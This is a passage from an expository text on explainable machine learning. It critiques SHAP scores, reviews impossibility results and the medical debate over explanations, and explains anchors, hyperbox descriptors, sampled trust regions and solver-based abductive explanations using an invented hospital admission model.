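Even with independent features and exact averages, the ranking can be wrong. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output. For the first patient, the only such set is age and saturation, so urea and confusion are irrelevant even though their scores aren't zero.

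This is the mildest of four faults in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). In the worst, a relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one doesn't. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny example with two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
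| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

In the top row's case, only a change in the first feature can alter the output, yet SHAP gives that feature exactly 0 and the second one +0.25. The expected output starts at the average, 0.75. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it after the second lowers it by 0.25. SHAP averages these two shifts, so they cancel.

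The researchers designed such models to produce misleading scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) shows how to get the desired scores by choosing the outputs at the ends of a decision tree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends this to cases where an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The 2023 paper left for future research the question of how often ordinary hospital or lending models behave like this. SHAP measures an average, and the second feature in the table does matter on average, so defending its score on those grounds seems fair. However, people who ask why a particular patient should be admitted aren't asking about an average.

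Létoffé and colleagues want to keep the Shapley formula and replace v(S) with a function based on logic. For instance, v(S) could be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. The first patient's scores would then be 0.5 each for age and saturation and 0 for the other two features, which is much closer to what a doctor would expect. The scores still wouldn't give the values at which the output changes.

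### Whether the scores beat guessing

The sign of a feature's SHAP score doesn't always show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower a model's output. A loan applicant who used the sign to predict the effect of a higher income on a lender's model could be misled. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP score of +2, yet any increase in x would lower their output.

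In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers every method whose scores are *complete* and *linear*. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the output and the average output. They are linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

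Take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and any procedure that uses the scores to choose between them. If the procedure detects every falling model with a probability of at least 80%, it will also call some rising model falling with a probability of at least 80%, so in the worst case it does no better than a biased coin.

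The proof works because the scores also depend on the model's outputs far from the applicant. Changing those outputs can give the score any value, even if the model's behaviour near the applicant stays fixed. A model whose output rises near the applicant can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there. The model only has to be flexible enough to allow such changes, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

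This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and used the scores to predict how the output would change when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

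The finding matters for the entry criteria of clinical trials, which determine whom a result applies to. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials that treated criteria with Shapley values near zero as having "no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". A Shapley value near zero doesn't establish that a criterion has no effect, so it doesn't by itself justify dropping the criterion to admit more patients.

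Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test it by running the model many times. Their example tests whether a 5% change in a set of 10 features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. At a millisecond per run, that would take 20 seconds.

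### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues make the most general version of this criticism in a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026. Their exact definition compares two classes of functions. F_predict contains every function that fits both the user's background knowledge and the output for one patient. F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation would also be valid. Each class allows certain combinations of outputs for a random sample of other patients. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

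An explanation can be *non-trivial*, Günther and colleagues' term for F_explain being smaller than F_predict, and still be of little use. Suppose the user knows that f is a decision tree, and the explanation is its slope at the patient's values. A tree's output is flat between jumps, so the slope is zero practically everywhere. Learning that the slope is zero rules out trees that jump at exactly this patient's values, but it doesn't help the user predict the output for anyone else.

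SHAP scores can contain information about other patients, and in the invented model they contain a surprising amount. For a doctor who knew only that the model uses the four yes-or-no tests, the stated condition left 4,096 possible rules. The four SHAP scores, even rounded to two decimals, leave only the actual rule. But finding it requires knowing about the four tests and the 16 equally likely types, and doing algebra that no doctor in an emergency department is going to do.

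They stop being informative when the model could be more complicated. These are the main results for gradients, meaning the slope of the output in each feature, and for SHAP:

| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if the user knows that f is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | A function whose slope is limited and can't change faster than a known rate; a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
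| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one for each feature | A decision tree with a limit on its depth |

The gradient result holds even for functions that are straight lines apart from tiny wiggles. Such a function can be given any slope at the patient's values by changing it only in a neighbourhood small enough to contain no other patient in the sample. This method fails if the slope can change only gradually, because a change at one point then affects its surroundings too.

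SHAP scores depend on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A very deep tree can isolate those cases in narrow regions and produce any outputs elsewhere. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K end points, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight. Once a sample of patients has reached every end point, the scores can no longer be adjusted.

The SHAP theorem assumes that features are continuous, so two patients almost never share a value. Real ages and saturations are whole numbers, and patients often share them. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a grid, as long as the data can fall in any cell. But SHAP counts as informative if it rules out even one combination of outputs. A grid of ages, saturations and urea levels has many thousands of cells, and four scores reveal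 little about the outputs in them.

Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative in the sense above, any finite number of them are too. So a doctor who has seen hundreds of these explanations still can't be certain how the model works. The doctor might learn what the model probably does, but the theory doesn't yet cover that possibility.

The practical advice is to add what is missing, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that its output is stable near the patient. The programme for NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, lists a December talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the researchers, proposes attaching concrete and valid interpretations to explanations. Explanation cards, covered in a later section, are one way to do this.

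### The dispute in medicine

Doctors have a further problem, which would remain even if the scores described the model perfectly. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients whose kidney disease had known causes, and trained a model on 20,000 of them. On 100,000 new simulated patients, it gave someone with the disease a higher risk than someone without it 80% of the time. The SHAP scores would have misled anyone who took them for medical facts:

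- Insulin prescriptions ranked first, although insulin had no effect on the disease. Diabetes caused both, and the model had no data on diabetes.
- Smoking ranked last, although it was a cause. It acted by raising blood pressure, which the model already knew.
- Higher age lowered the predicted risk, although age raised the true risk. Old people are in hospital for many reasons, so a young person in hospital was more likely to have kidney disease.

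These scores accurately describe patterns that the model correctly learned from the data. But a patient who stopped taking insulin because of them could be seriously harmed. Carriero and colleagues stress that models simple enough to read carry the same risk. Stated conditions carry it too, since "applies to patients on insulin" would be no more causal than a high score for insulin.

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues made an influential case against post-hoc explanations in medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises it together with similar criticism. The explanations only approximate how the model reached its output, and even a perfect account would not show that the output is right. Explanations have also often failed to help in experiments. People trusted a system about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one,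 and some explanations made them more inclined to follow the computer uncritically.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. Scientific models are often literally false too, but still help people understand things.

Explanations have three claimed benefits. First, they can help users predict how a system's output will change when its inputs change, as a 2021 experiment found. Second, they can make doctors more accurate. In a 2024 study, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output included a heatmap than when it didn't, because they were better at telling when to overrule the AI. Third, explanations can help doctors justify a decision if the hospital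 also tells them how the developers built and tested the system.

The radiology result is the strongest part of this defence, because it measures what hospitals care about and can't be refuted by a theorem about decision functions. But it covers only one task and one kind of heatmap, and Hatherley and colleagues themselves ask for more research on when explanations help. The claim about prediction is weaker, because in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP barely beat guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change. Users may do better with simple models, as the theory of Günther and colleagues would suggest. So it seems that scores can be useful, as the defenders argue, even though doctors shouldn't treat them as an account of what the model would do for other patients.

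### What attribution is good for

Attribution scores work well for models that add up points. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 20 points for each missed payment, and applicants have missed one payment on average. If the features are independent, someone who has missed three gets a SHAP score of −20 × (3 − 1) = −40 for this feature. If the lender also discloses that the model is additive, the applicant can work out that avoiding each missed payment would have added 20 points. Gradients are similarly reliable for very small changes in any smooth model.

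Developers can also use scores to look for bugs. If a model for chest X-rays gives a high score to a hospital's watermark, they should remove the watermark from a few images and see whether the output changes. If the score was misleading, they will have wasted only a few minutes. But a score near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the watermark.

Finally, scores, like stated conditions, can prompt a doctor to think again. The patient with chronic lung disease would also get +0.35 for saturation, which could remind the doctor that 89% is normal for that patient. But the doctor couldn't tell from the score that the model would stop recommending admission if the saturation test no longer counted.

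## Rules and regions found by sampling the model

To find a stated condition for an existing model, developers can run the model on many variations of a case, record which ones get the same output, and look for a short rule that describes them. They don't need to see inside the model, so this works even for software a hospital has bought from a supplier. The rule supports only the same-output claim, usually weakened to something like "the output is the same for at least 95% of the cases in the region".

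### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the best-known method of this kind two years after they published LIME. An *anchor* is an if-then rule A that is true of the explained case x and nearly always goes with the same output. Two numbers describe such a rule:

precision(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ]

coverage(A) = P[ z satisfies A ]

Here z is a random case from a distribution D, which the developers choose. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule A that get the same output as x, and coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy A. A is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Precision measures agreement with the model's own output, so even a model that is always wrong can have anchors with a precision of 1.

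Nobody can compute the precision exactly for a complicated model. The method therefore accepts a rule if its precision reaches τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05. Among the rules that pass, it looks for the one with the largest coverage:

1. Start with an empty rule, which is true of everybody.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one more fact about the case, such as "65 or over".
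3. For each candidate, draw random cases that satisfy it, run the model on them and count how many get the same output.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision.
5. If any of them passes, remember the one with the largest coverage. Then go back to step 2, and stop when no candidate could beat that coverage.

Sampling every candidate equally would waste runs of the model, so an algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision and samples more from the candidates that are hard to tell apart. To find the single best rule, for example, it samples from the best candidate so far and from whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the best candidate's lower bound.

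Keeping ten candidates instead of one, a method called *beam search*, lets the program recover from a poor early choice. The program can also discard any candidate with less coverage than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions never increases a rule's coverage.

For the invented patient, who is 72 and has a saturation of 89%, a urea of 5 and no confusion, the 16 equally likely types of patient give these exact values:

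| Rule | Precision for "admit" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Saturation under 92% | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Urea 7 or below | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Not confused | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 65 or over and saturation under 92% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 65 or over and urea 7 or below | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The precisions are the same averages that went into the SHAP scores, since "admit" counts as 1. No single condition passes, and of the six possible pairs, only age with saturation does. Adding a third condition would halve the coverage, so the search ends with "65 or over and under 92%", the bracket of the model's rule that this patient satisfies.

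The program has to estimate these values from samples. If a rule's true precision were 0.95, the probability that 59 sampled patients would all get "admit" would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So about 60 runs are enough to accept the pair. In practice it takes somewhat more, because the program tests several rules and checks the results repeatedly.

### The same model in another hospital

Precision depends on which patients D contains. Suppose 95% of the patients aged 65 or over in one hospital have a saturation under 92%, and nothing else changes. The model recommends admission for all of those, and for a quarter of the other 5%, who may have high urea and confusion. The precision of "65 or over" is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.9625, which passes the threshold. Its coverage is 0.5, and adding the saturation condition would reduce it to 0.475, so the program selects the age rule alone.

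The doctor's screen would then show "applies to patients aged 65 or over", with no mention of oxygen, although the model has not changed. In a hospital where half of the older patients have low saturation, this rule matches the model's recommendation for only 62.5% of older patients. Even in the first hospital, the rule fails where a doctor would most need it, among older patients with normal saturation, because the model recommends admission for only one in four of them.

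The rule also depends on how the program draws its samples. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and fill in the rest of the row from a dataset. If the program takes the rest from patients of any age, a 72-year-old may get a 30-year-old's oxygen reading. Suppose half of the first hospital's patients are under 65, and half of those have low saturation. Then 72.5% of all patients have low saturation, and the age rule's estimated precision is 0.725 + 0.275 × 0.25 = 0.79. The program therefore adds the saturation condition after all, so the less realistic samples lead to a better description of the model.

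Anchors also share a problem with LIME. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the distributions behind the two methods are closely related. Both can include combinations of values that never occur in reality. Slack and colleagues used a program against LIME that detects altered cases and treats them differently, and the same trick might therefore work against anchors. The problem is most extreme with photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues kept a few patches of a picture of a beagle and laid other pictures over the rest, which produced dogs underwater and dogs without legs. They list designing realistic distributions as an unsolved problem.

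The best choice of D probably depends on its purpose. Real patients are the right choice if the doctor wants to know how often the rule will hold in this hospital, while more varied cases are better for finding out which features the model relies on. A precision of 0.96 means little unless the developers say which cases they measured it on.

### Narrow and conflicting rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three datasets, covering income, the re-arrest of released prisoners and loan repayment. They trained three models on each, found anchors for one set of people and checked them on another. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, so the rules mostly predicted the model's output correctly for the new people they covered. Applying LIME's weights to every new case would have predicted it correctly only 66% to 81% of the time.

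The average anchor covered only 17% to 29% of people in the loan data, 8% to 11% in the income data, and 1% to 7% in the re-arrest data. Showing a user several anchors can increase coverage if the program picks ones that apply to different people. For one re-arrest model, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the dataset, while a single anchor covered 4.8% on average.

The rules are narrowest for cases close to the model's decision boundary. One model gave a married factory worker a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, his country and his level of education. A rule like that applies to hardly anyone else, though it shows the user that almost any change could alter the output. Raising the required precision makes rules narrower still, as *ReasonX* (2026) found in a test on 100 cases. ReasonX is a rival tool that fits a decision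 tree to imitate the model and takes its rules from the tree. Its rules were longer than anchors on average, but had higher precision and coverage.

A case can also have several anchors. For example, a confused 72-year-old with a saturation of 89% and a urea of 9 satisfies both brackets of the invented model's rule. The anchors "65 or over and under 92%" and "urea above 7 and confused" each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so the program could return either. A doctor who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that the patient could go home once the confusion cleared.

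Anchors for different cases can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because anchors have high precision, and high precision does limit how much conflicting anchors can overlap. If one anchor for "admit" and another for "don't admit" have equal coverage and a precision of 0.95, every patient who satisfies both is an exception to one of them. Such patients can therefore make up at most 5% + 5% = 10% of the patients each anchor covers.

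Rules can still conflict, even if this is unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used a logic solver to check whether any possible case satisfies two rules with different outputs, and found that the anchors method does not prevent such conflicts. Their test is strict, because it counts a conflict even if no real person ever fits both rules. When a conflict does arise in software a doctor is using, the original advice is to alert the user and perhaps raise τ, which reduces coverage.

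### The cost of running the model

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MAnchors* that finding one anchor can take hours in some settings, because the program may run the model thousands of times. Their method runs the normal search for a case unlike any it has stored, and saves a rough rule, with a precision of about 0.8, from partway through that search. When a similar case arrives, the method replaces the features in the saved rule with the closest ones in the new case and resumes the normal search from there.

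| Model and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), a language model, judging film reviews | 513 s | 59 s | 8.74 times |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.1 s | 18.9 s | 1.69 times |
| YOLOv8, classifying images | 61.3 s | 31.9 s | 1.92 times |
| Random forest, predicting income | 8.5 s | 4.0 s | 2.11 times |
| Small neural network, predicting income | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87 times |

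For Llama 3, MAnchors needed 87% fewer samples. Average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the rules grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which under the definition above requires only 40% confidence that a rule passes. Stricter settings might give different results.

The speed-up matters most for large language models. A hospital model that uses a table of vital signs is more like the case in the last row, where the original method already takes only a quarter of a second. Faster sampling also doesn't solve the problems of narrow rules and choosing D.

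### Boxes instead of fixed values

The worked example was easier than usual because its four tests already contained the model's own cut-offs. The standard program either fixes a feature at its value in the explained case or lets it vary freely. It doesn't search for cut-offs, so developers who want ranges have to divide ages and readings into bins beforehand. Suppose they divide patients into "under 60" and "60 or over", and 5% of the older group are under 65. The rule "60 or over and under 92%" then has a precision of 0.9625 and passes the 0.95 threshold, although the model doesn't use 60 as a cut-off. If 20% of the older group are under 65, the rule's precision is 0.85, and no combination of bins reaches 0.95.

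Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, search for the feature ranges directly. Their explanation is a *hyperbox*, with an interval for each numerical feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical feature. They look for the largest box that contains the case and has every model output inside it within a chosen range, so the target precision is 1.

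Their example is a woman who wants to borrow €4,000 for a car. The model puts her in the moderate-risk class, and the bank rejects her. These are some of the changes that would leave her in that class:

| Feature | Applicant | If only this feature changes | If all features may change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19–75 | 19–22 |
| Amount | €4,000 | €2,127–8,424 | €4,000–5,389 |
| Duration | 30 months | 6–44 months | 26–33 months |
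| Housing | Rents | Any | Rents |
| Savings | Little | Any | Any |

The middle column lists separate semifactuals, and the last column is the box. The bank could truthfully tell her that the model would put her in the same class at age 75, or if she asked for only €2,127, but it couldn't promise this for both changes at once. The box allows for combinations of changes, but it is much smaller and doesn't cover what will happen when she turns 23.

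Finding the largest box is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly when there are many features. Dandl and colleagues first find how far each feature can change by itself, since the final box can't extend further than that. They then adapt one of three existing methods. MaxBox starts with a large box and cuts away cases with a different output. PRIM peels off thin slices, then tries to add some back. MAIRE starts at the case itself and expands.

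A benchmark compared the three box methods with anchors, using a target precision of 1 and 20 bins for each numerical feature. It covered six datasets, four kinds of model and five cases for each combination. All three box methods had better coverage and precision on average than anchors, and needed 184 model runs per case instead of about 26,000. MaxBox was the most precise. PRIM found the widest boxes, but in some of them the model gave different outputs for newly sampled cases.

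This isn't surprising with so few runs. *RCProb* (2026), which concerns rules extracted from groups of decision trees, warns that a rule can have a precision of 1 on a handful of training records while the region remains very uncertain. Dandl and colleagues added a final step that samples new cases, shrinks the box where it finds exceptions and extends it where it finds none. The step improved every method and narrowed the differences between them, but took about 57,000 extra runs per case. Even then, only 35% to 43% of the boxes were as large as they could be when checked on new samples.

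On the invented model, a perfect search would return the box "65 or over, under 92%, any urea, confused or not" for the first patient. It would not need bins, which is a clear advantage over anchors. For a real model with dozens of features, the benchmark suggests that the box will be roughly right but somewhat too small or too large.

### Certifying a region by sampling

Another method starts with an existing explanation, such as a set of LIME weights, and looks for the largest cube around the case in which the explanation remains accurate (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024, *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*). Accuracy is measured by *fidelity*, which is 1 minus the gap between the model's output and the output that the explanation predicts. If the explanation is "the output is the same as here", the cube is a region where that claim remains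 accurate.

The program tests a cube by sampling cases inside it. If every sample meets the required fidelity, the program tries a larger cube. Otherwise, it tries a size between the last cube that passed and the one that failed. After ten rounds, it reports the largest cube that passed. The simplest strategy samples the cube evenly. A more elaborate strategy picks a few scattered starting points, samples around each, and repeatedly drops the half with the highest fidelity, so that it takes most of its samples where a failure seems most likely.

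If a share s of the cube consists of exceptions, the probability that Q evenly spread samples miss all of them is

(1 − s)^Q ≤ e^(−Qs)

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove bounds of this form for all their strategies. With 1,000 samples and exceptions in 1% of the cube, the probability of missing all the exceptions is about 1 in 20,000. If the exceptions fill only one ten-thousandth of the cube, the probability rises to 90%. Nobody knows s beforehand, so the program has to estimate it from the same samples, and the estimate can't include exceptions that those samples missed.

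On an artificial function with a known correct answer, the methods found cubes close to the right size. With 10 features, the cube should have extended 0.1 in each direction, and 10,000 samples per test gave averages between 0.1 and 0.117. The cube at the higher figure was too large, which is the dangerous kind of error because it included cases where the explanation failed. With 10 samples per test, one strategy averaged 0.142. An adapted optimisation tool found similar cubes but was usually far slower. With 1,000 features it took 289 seconds, while the new methods took between 0.6 and 14 seconds.

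The regions can also reduce the work of explaining a whole dataset. On a set of home-loan applications with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues reused each LIME explanation for other applicants inside its cube, so they needed about a tenth as many explanations and under 20% of the runs. The cubes for LIME were typically much larger than those for SHAP.

However, a cube is an awkward shape for a stated condition because it extends equally far in every direction. The first invented patient is 7 years above the age cut-off but only 3 percentage points below the saturation cut-off. In raw units and whole numbers, the largest safe cube therefore covers ages 70 to 74, saturations of 87% to 91% and urea levels of 3 to 7. The model recommends admission for everyone in that cube, but a doctor can't use it for a patient of 68. Rescaling the features would change the shape, but somebody would have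 to decide how many years of age equal one point of saturation.

### Whether an anchor supports a claim about averages

The most fundamental objection to sampled rules comes from Günther and colleagues, who proved that anchors with a precision below 1 are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Uninformative here means that the anchors rule out no combination of outputs for a sample of other patients. An anchor becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit or if the precision is exactly 1.

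An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is compatible with the model outputting "don't admit" for any given 20 patients who satisfy the rule. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny region with that output and make up for the small effect on the rule's precision elsewhere. A perfect anchor rules this out because it allows no exceptions.

The proof doesn't defeat a claim about average behaviour, because it relies on choosing the tree after the 20 patients are known, whereas a hospital installs the model before its patients arrive. If patients come at random from the population on which the developers measured the rule's 95% precision, then for a tree of any depth, the chance that 20 in a row who satisfy the rule all get "don't admit" is 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26. The chance that at least 90 of the next 100 who satisfy it get "admit" is about 99%.

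An earlier version of the paper used a different definition, based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. This measure averages over random samples, but anchors also fail to meet that definition because the best-fitting function can still differ for each sample.

The theorem shows how much the average claim depends on random arrival. The exceptions to a rule can all belong to one recognisable group, as in the hospital where the age rule had a precision of 0.9625 and every exception was an older patient with normal saturation. The same rule would usually fail in a clinic where nearly all older patients have normal saturation. So a sampled rule can support the claim "this holds for about 96% of the older patients admitted to our emergency department last year", but not a guarantee about an individual patient.

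That promise holds only if the precision is exactly 1, which sampling can't establish. After 10,000 runs with no exceptions, the developers can be 95% confident only that exceptions make up less than about 3 in 10,000 cases. To show that there are none, they have to reason about the model itself.

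## Conditions proved to hold for every input

Developers with access to a model's internals can translate the model into formulas and search for exceptions to a rule with a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. If the solver proves there are no exceptions, the model gives the same output for every case the rule covers, however rare. A hospital can't do this if its software supplier keeps the model secret, but it could still sample the model's outputs.

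The basic result of such a search is an *abductive explanation*. Other names for it are "prime-implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason". As Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) define it in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, it is a set S of features that guarantees the output for a case x:

for every possible case z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

S must also be minimal, meaning that if any feature were removed from it, the remaining features at this patient's values would no longer guarantee the output whatever the other features are. "Every possible case" means every combination of values within ranges that the developers set beforehand, such as ages from 18 to 120. The proof doesn't cover a patient whose readings fall outside those ranges.

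Unlike anchors, these rules can never contradict each other. If a case satisfied one rule for "admit" and another for "don't admit", f would have to give both outputs, but it gives only one output per case.

### Removing features one at a time

The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the patient's value and frees them one by one. Each time, the solver looks for a counterexample, which is a case that agrees with the patient on the remaining fixed features but gets a different output. If there is none, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. For the invented patient, who is 72 and has a saturation of 89%, a urea of 5 and no confusion, it runs like this:

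| Feature freed | Still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea | Age 72, saturation 89%, not confused | None | Drop urea |
| Confusion | Age 72, saturation 89% | None | Drop confusion |
| Age | Saturation 89% | Age 50, urea 5, not confused | Keep age |
| Saturation | Age 72 | Saturation 96%, urea 5, not confused | Keep saturation |

The explanation is therefore "72 years old with a saturation of 89%".

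After freeing urea and confusion, the solver looks for values of them that make "(65 or over and under 92%) or (urea above 7 and confused)" false. No values do, because an age of 72 and a saturation of 89% make the first bracket true, which makes the whole rule true whatever the urea and confusion are. The solver doesn't have to try patients one after another to establish this.

One pass through the features is enough, because freeing more features only adds cases to the region. Any counterexample already in the region stays there, so a feature that the algorithm had to keep remains necessary. A model with 30 features needs 30 checks, though each check may be slow.

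### Two explanations for one decision

A confused 72-year-old with a saturation of 89% and a urea of 9 passes all four of the model's tests. If the algorithm frees urea first, it ends with "72 years old with a saturation of 89%". If it frees age and saturation first, it finds no counterexample, because the other bracket of the rule still holds, and it ends with "a urea of 9 and confused". Both explanations are minimal and correct, and the order in which the features are listed determines which one the doctor sees.

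A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they took other values. For this patient, the changes must break both brackets, which gives four sets: age and urea, age and confusion, saturation and urea, and saturation and confusion. Each contains one feature from each abductive explanation. In general, every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, and a complete list of either kind is enough to construct all explanations of the other. Programs use this relationship to list every explanation.

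### From exact values to ranges

The condition "72 years old with a saturation of 89%" is too narrow, since it doesn't cover a 73-year-old patient. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues therefore widen each value as far as the guarantee allows, and call the result an *inflated explanation*. The formula stays the same except that zᵢ only has to lie in a set Eᵢ that contains xᵢ, and no Eᵢ can grow without allowing a counterexample.

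For the invented patient, the program first finds that age can rise to its upper limit, so the condition needs no maximum age. It then lowers the age one year at a time. It finds no counterexample down to 65, but at 64 the model can output "don't admit". Saturation can fall to zero and rise to 91%. With whole-number readings, the inflated explanation is "age 65 or over and saturation under 92%", which is the model's own rule for this patient. For a feature such as blood group, the program would try adding one value at a time.

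Large steps can produce a condition that is true but narrower than necessary. With steps of five years, for example, the program would accept 67, reject 62 and report "67 or over". Very small steps avoid this but need many checks. Models made of decision trees don't have this problem because they compare each feature with a limited number of cut-offs, so the program only has to try the intervals between them.

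Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each forest had 100 trees, and the 38 datasets had between 4 and 64 features. Finding and widening an explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, and an average of 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. The method widened features in the explanations for all but three datasets.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2025) replaces the steps with a calculation. To set the upper limit for saturation, the program finds the lowest value above the patient's 89% at which anyone in the region could get "don't admit". That is 92%, so the range ends just below it. Each feature needs only two such calculations, one for each end of its range, and there is no step size to choose.

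This should be faster than searching in small steps, but Rocha Filho and colleagues didn't time the two methods against each other. Across 12 datasets, their method's average time ranged from 0.014 to 0.099 seconds for linear models, which add up weighted features, and from 0.14 to 1.94 seconds for small neural networks.

They also tackle a problem that the invented patient doesn't have. In a model that adds up points, widening one feature uses up the slack that the others need, so the features that come first get wide ranges and the last may get none. A variant called Twostep first widens every feature only part of the way, then goes round again. For one patient whom a model classed as diabetic, it gave up a little of the glucose range in return for a wider range of body mass index (BMI):

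| | Patient | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 194 | 189.0–199 | 190.6–199 |
| BMI | 35.9 | 35.7–67.1 | 34.5–67.1 |

The extra round increased the running time by 7% to 156%. It changed the average width of the ranges by only −1.2% to +7.5%, but balanced ranges can cover more people even if they are no wider in total. On a dataset of glass samples, the number of records that an explanation covered rose by 73%, though only from 1.5 to 2.5.

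The most disappointing result is how few records each explanation covered. For the neural networks trained on the diabetes data, which has 768 records, an explanation covered about nine at best. On breast cancer data with 30 features, it covered an average of 1.07 records, including the one being explained. A doctor could rely completely on such a condition but might never see another patient who meets it.

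### Patients who cannot exist

A solver looks for counterexamples among all combinations of values, including impossible ones. Suppose the admission model used readings from two finger clips that always agree, and required both to be under 92%. The solver would find a counterexample in which one clip reads 89% and the other 96%, so the explanation would have to include both readings. If the developers add the constraint that the readings are equal, the explanation needs to include only one of them.

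An explanation computed without constraints is still correct, but it may include more conditions than it needs. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that every ordinary explanation contains one that is sufficient under the constraints. The shorter explanation is guaranteed only as long as the constraints hold.

Constraints also create a new problem, because they can make a feature sufficient even though the model doesn't use it. For example, if a model approves an X-ray for anyone who isn't pregnant, and only women can be pregnant, then "not pregnant" and "male" each guarantee approval for a male patient, although the model doesn't use the patient's sex. The number of these superfluous explanations can grow very large. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, which is "yes" exactly when enough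 of the others are. With 21 features, all of them "yes", the decision has 184,757 minimal explanations, and only one of them names the feature that the model uses.

Their remedy is to compare the explanations' regions, counting only possible cases, and discard any explanation whose region lies strictly inside another's. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, so it replaces "male". This makes the search considerably harder. Cooper and Amgoud suggest checking only a sample of possible cases, which takes much less computation, but the explanations of different decisions may then be inconsistent. The explanations are also no longer guaranteed to hold for cases outside the sample, and that guarantee was the reason for using a solver.

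### Guaranteeing the model's confidence

Many models output a confidence as well as a decision, but an abductive explanation guarantees only the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, June 2026) studies this in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score S. The model outputs "yes" if S is at least 0, and its confidence in "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−S)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%.

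One method computes the lowest confidence that any case in an explanation's region could get. It then uses a modified deletion algorithm that frees a feature only if this minimum stays above a chosen level. The ordinary algorithm is the special case in which the level is 50%.

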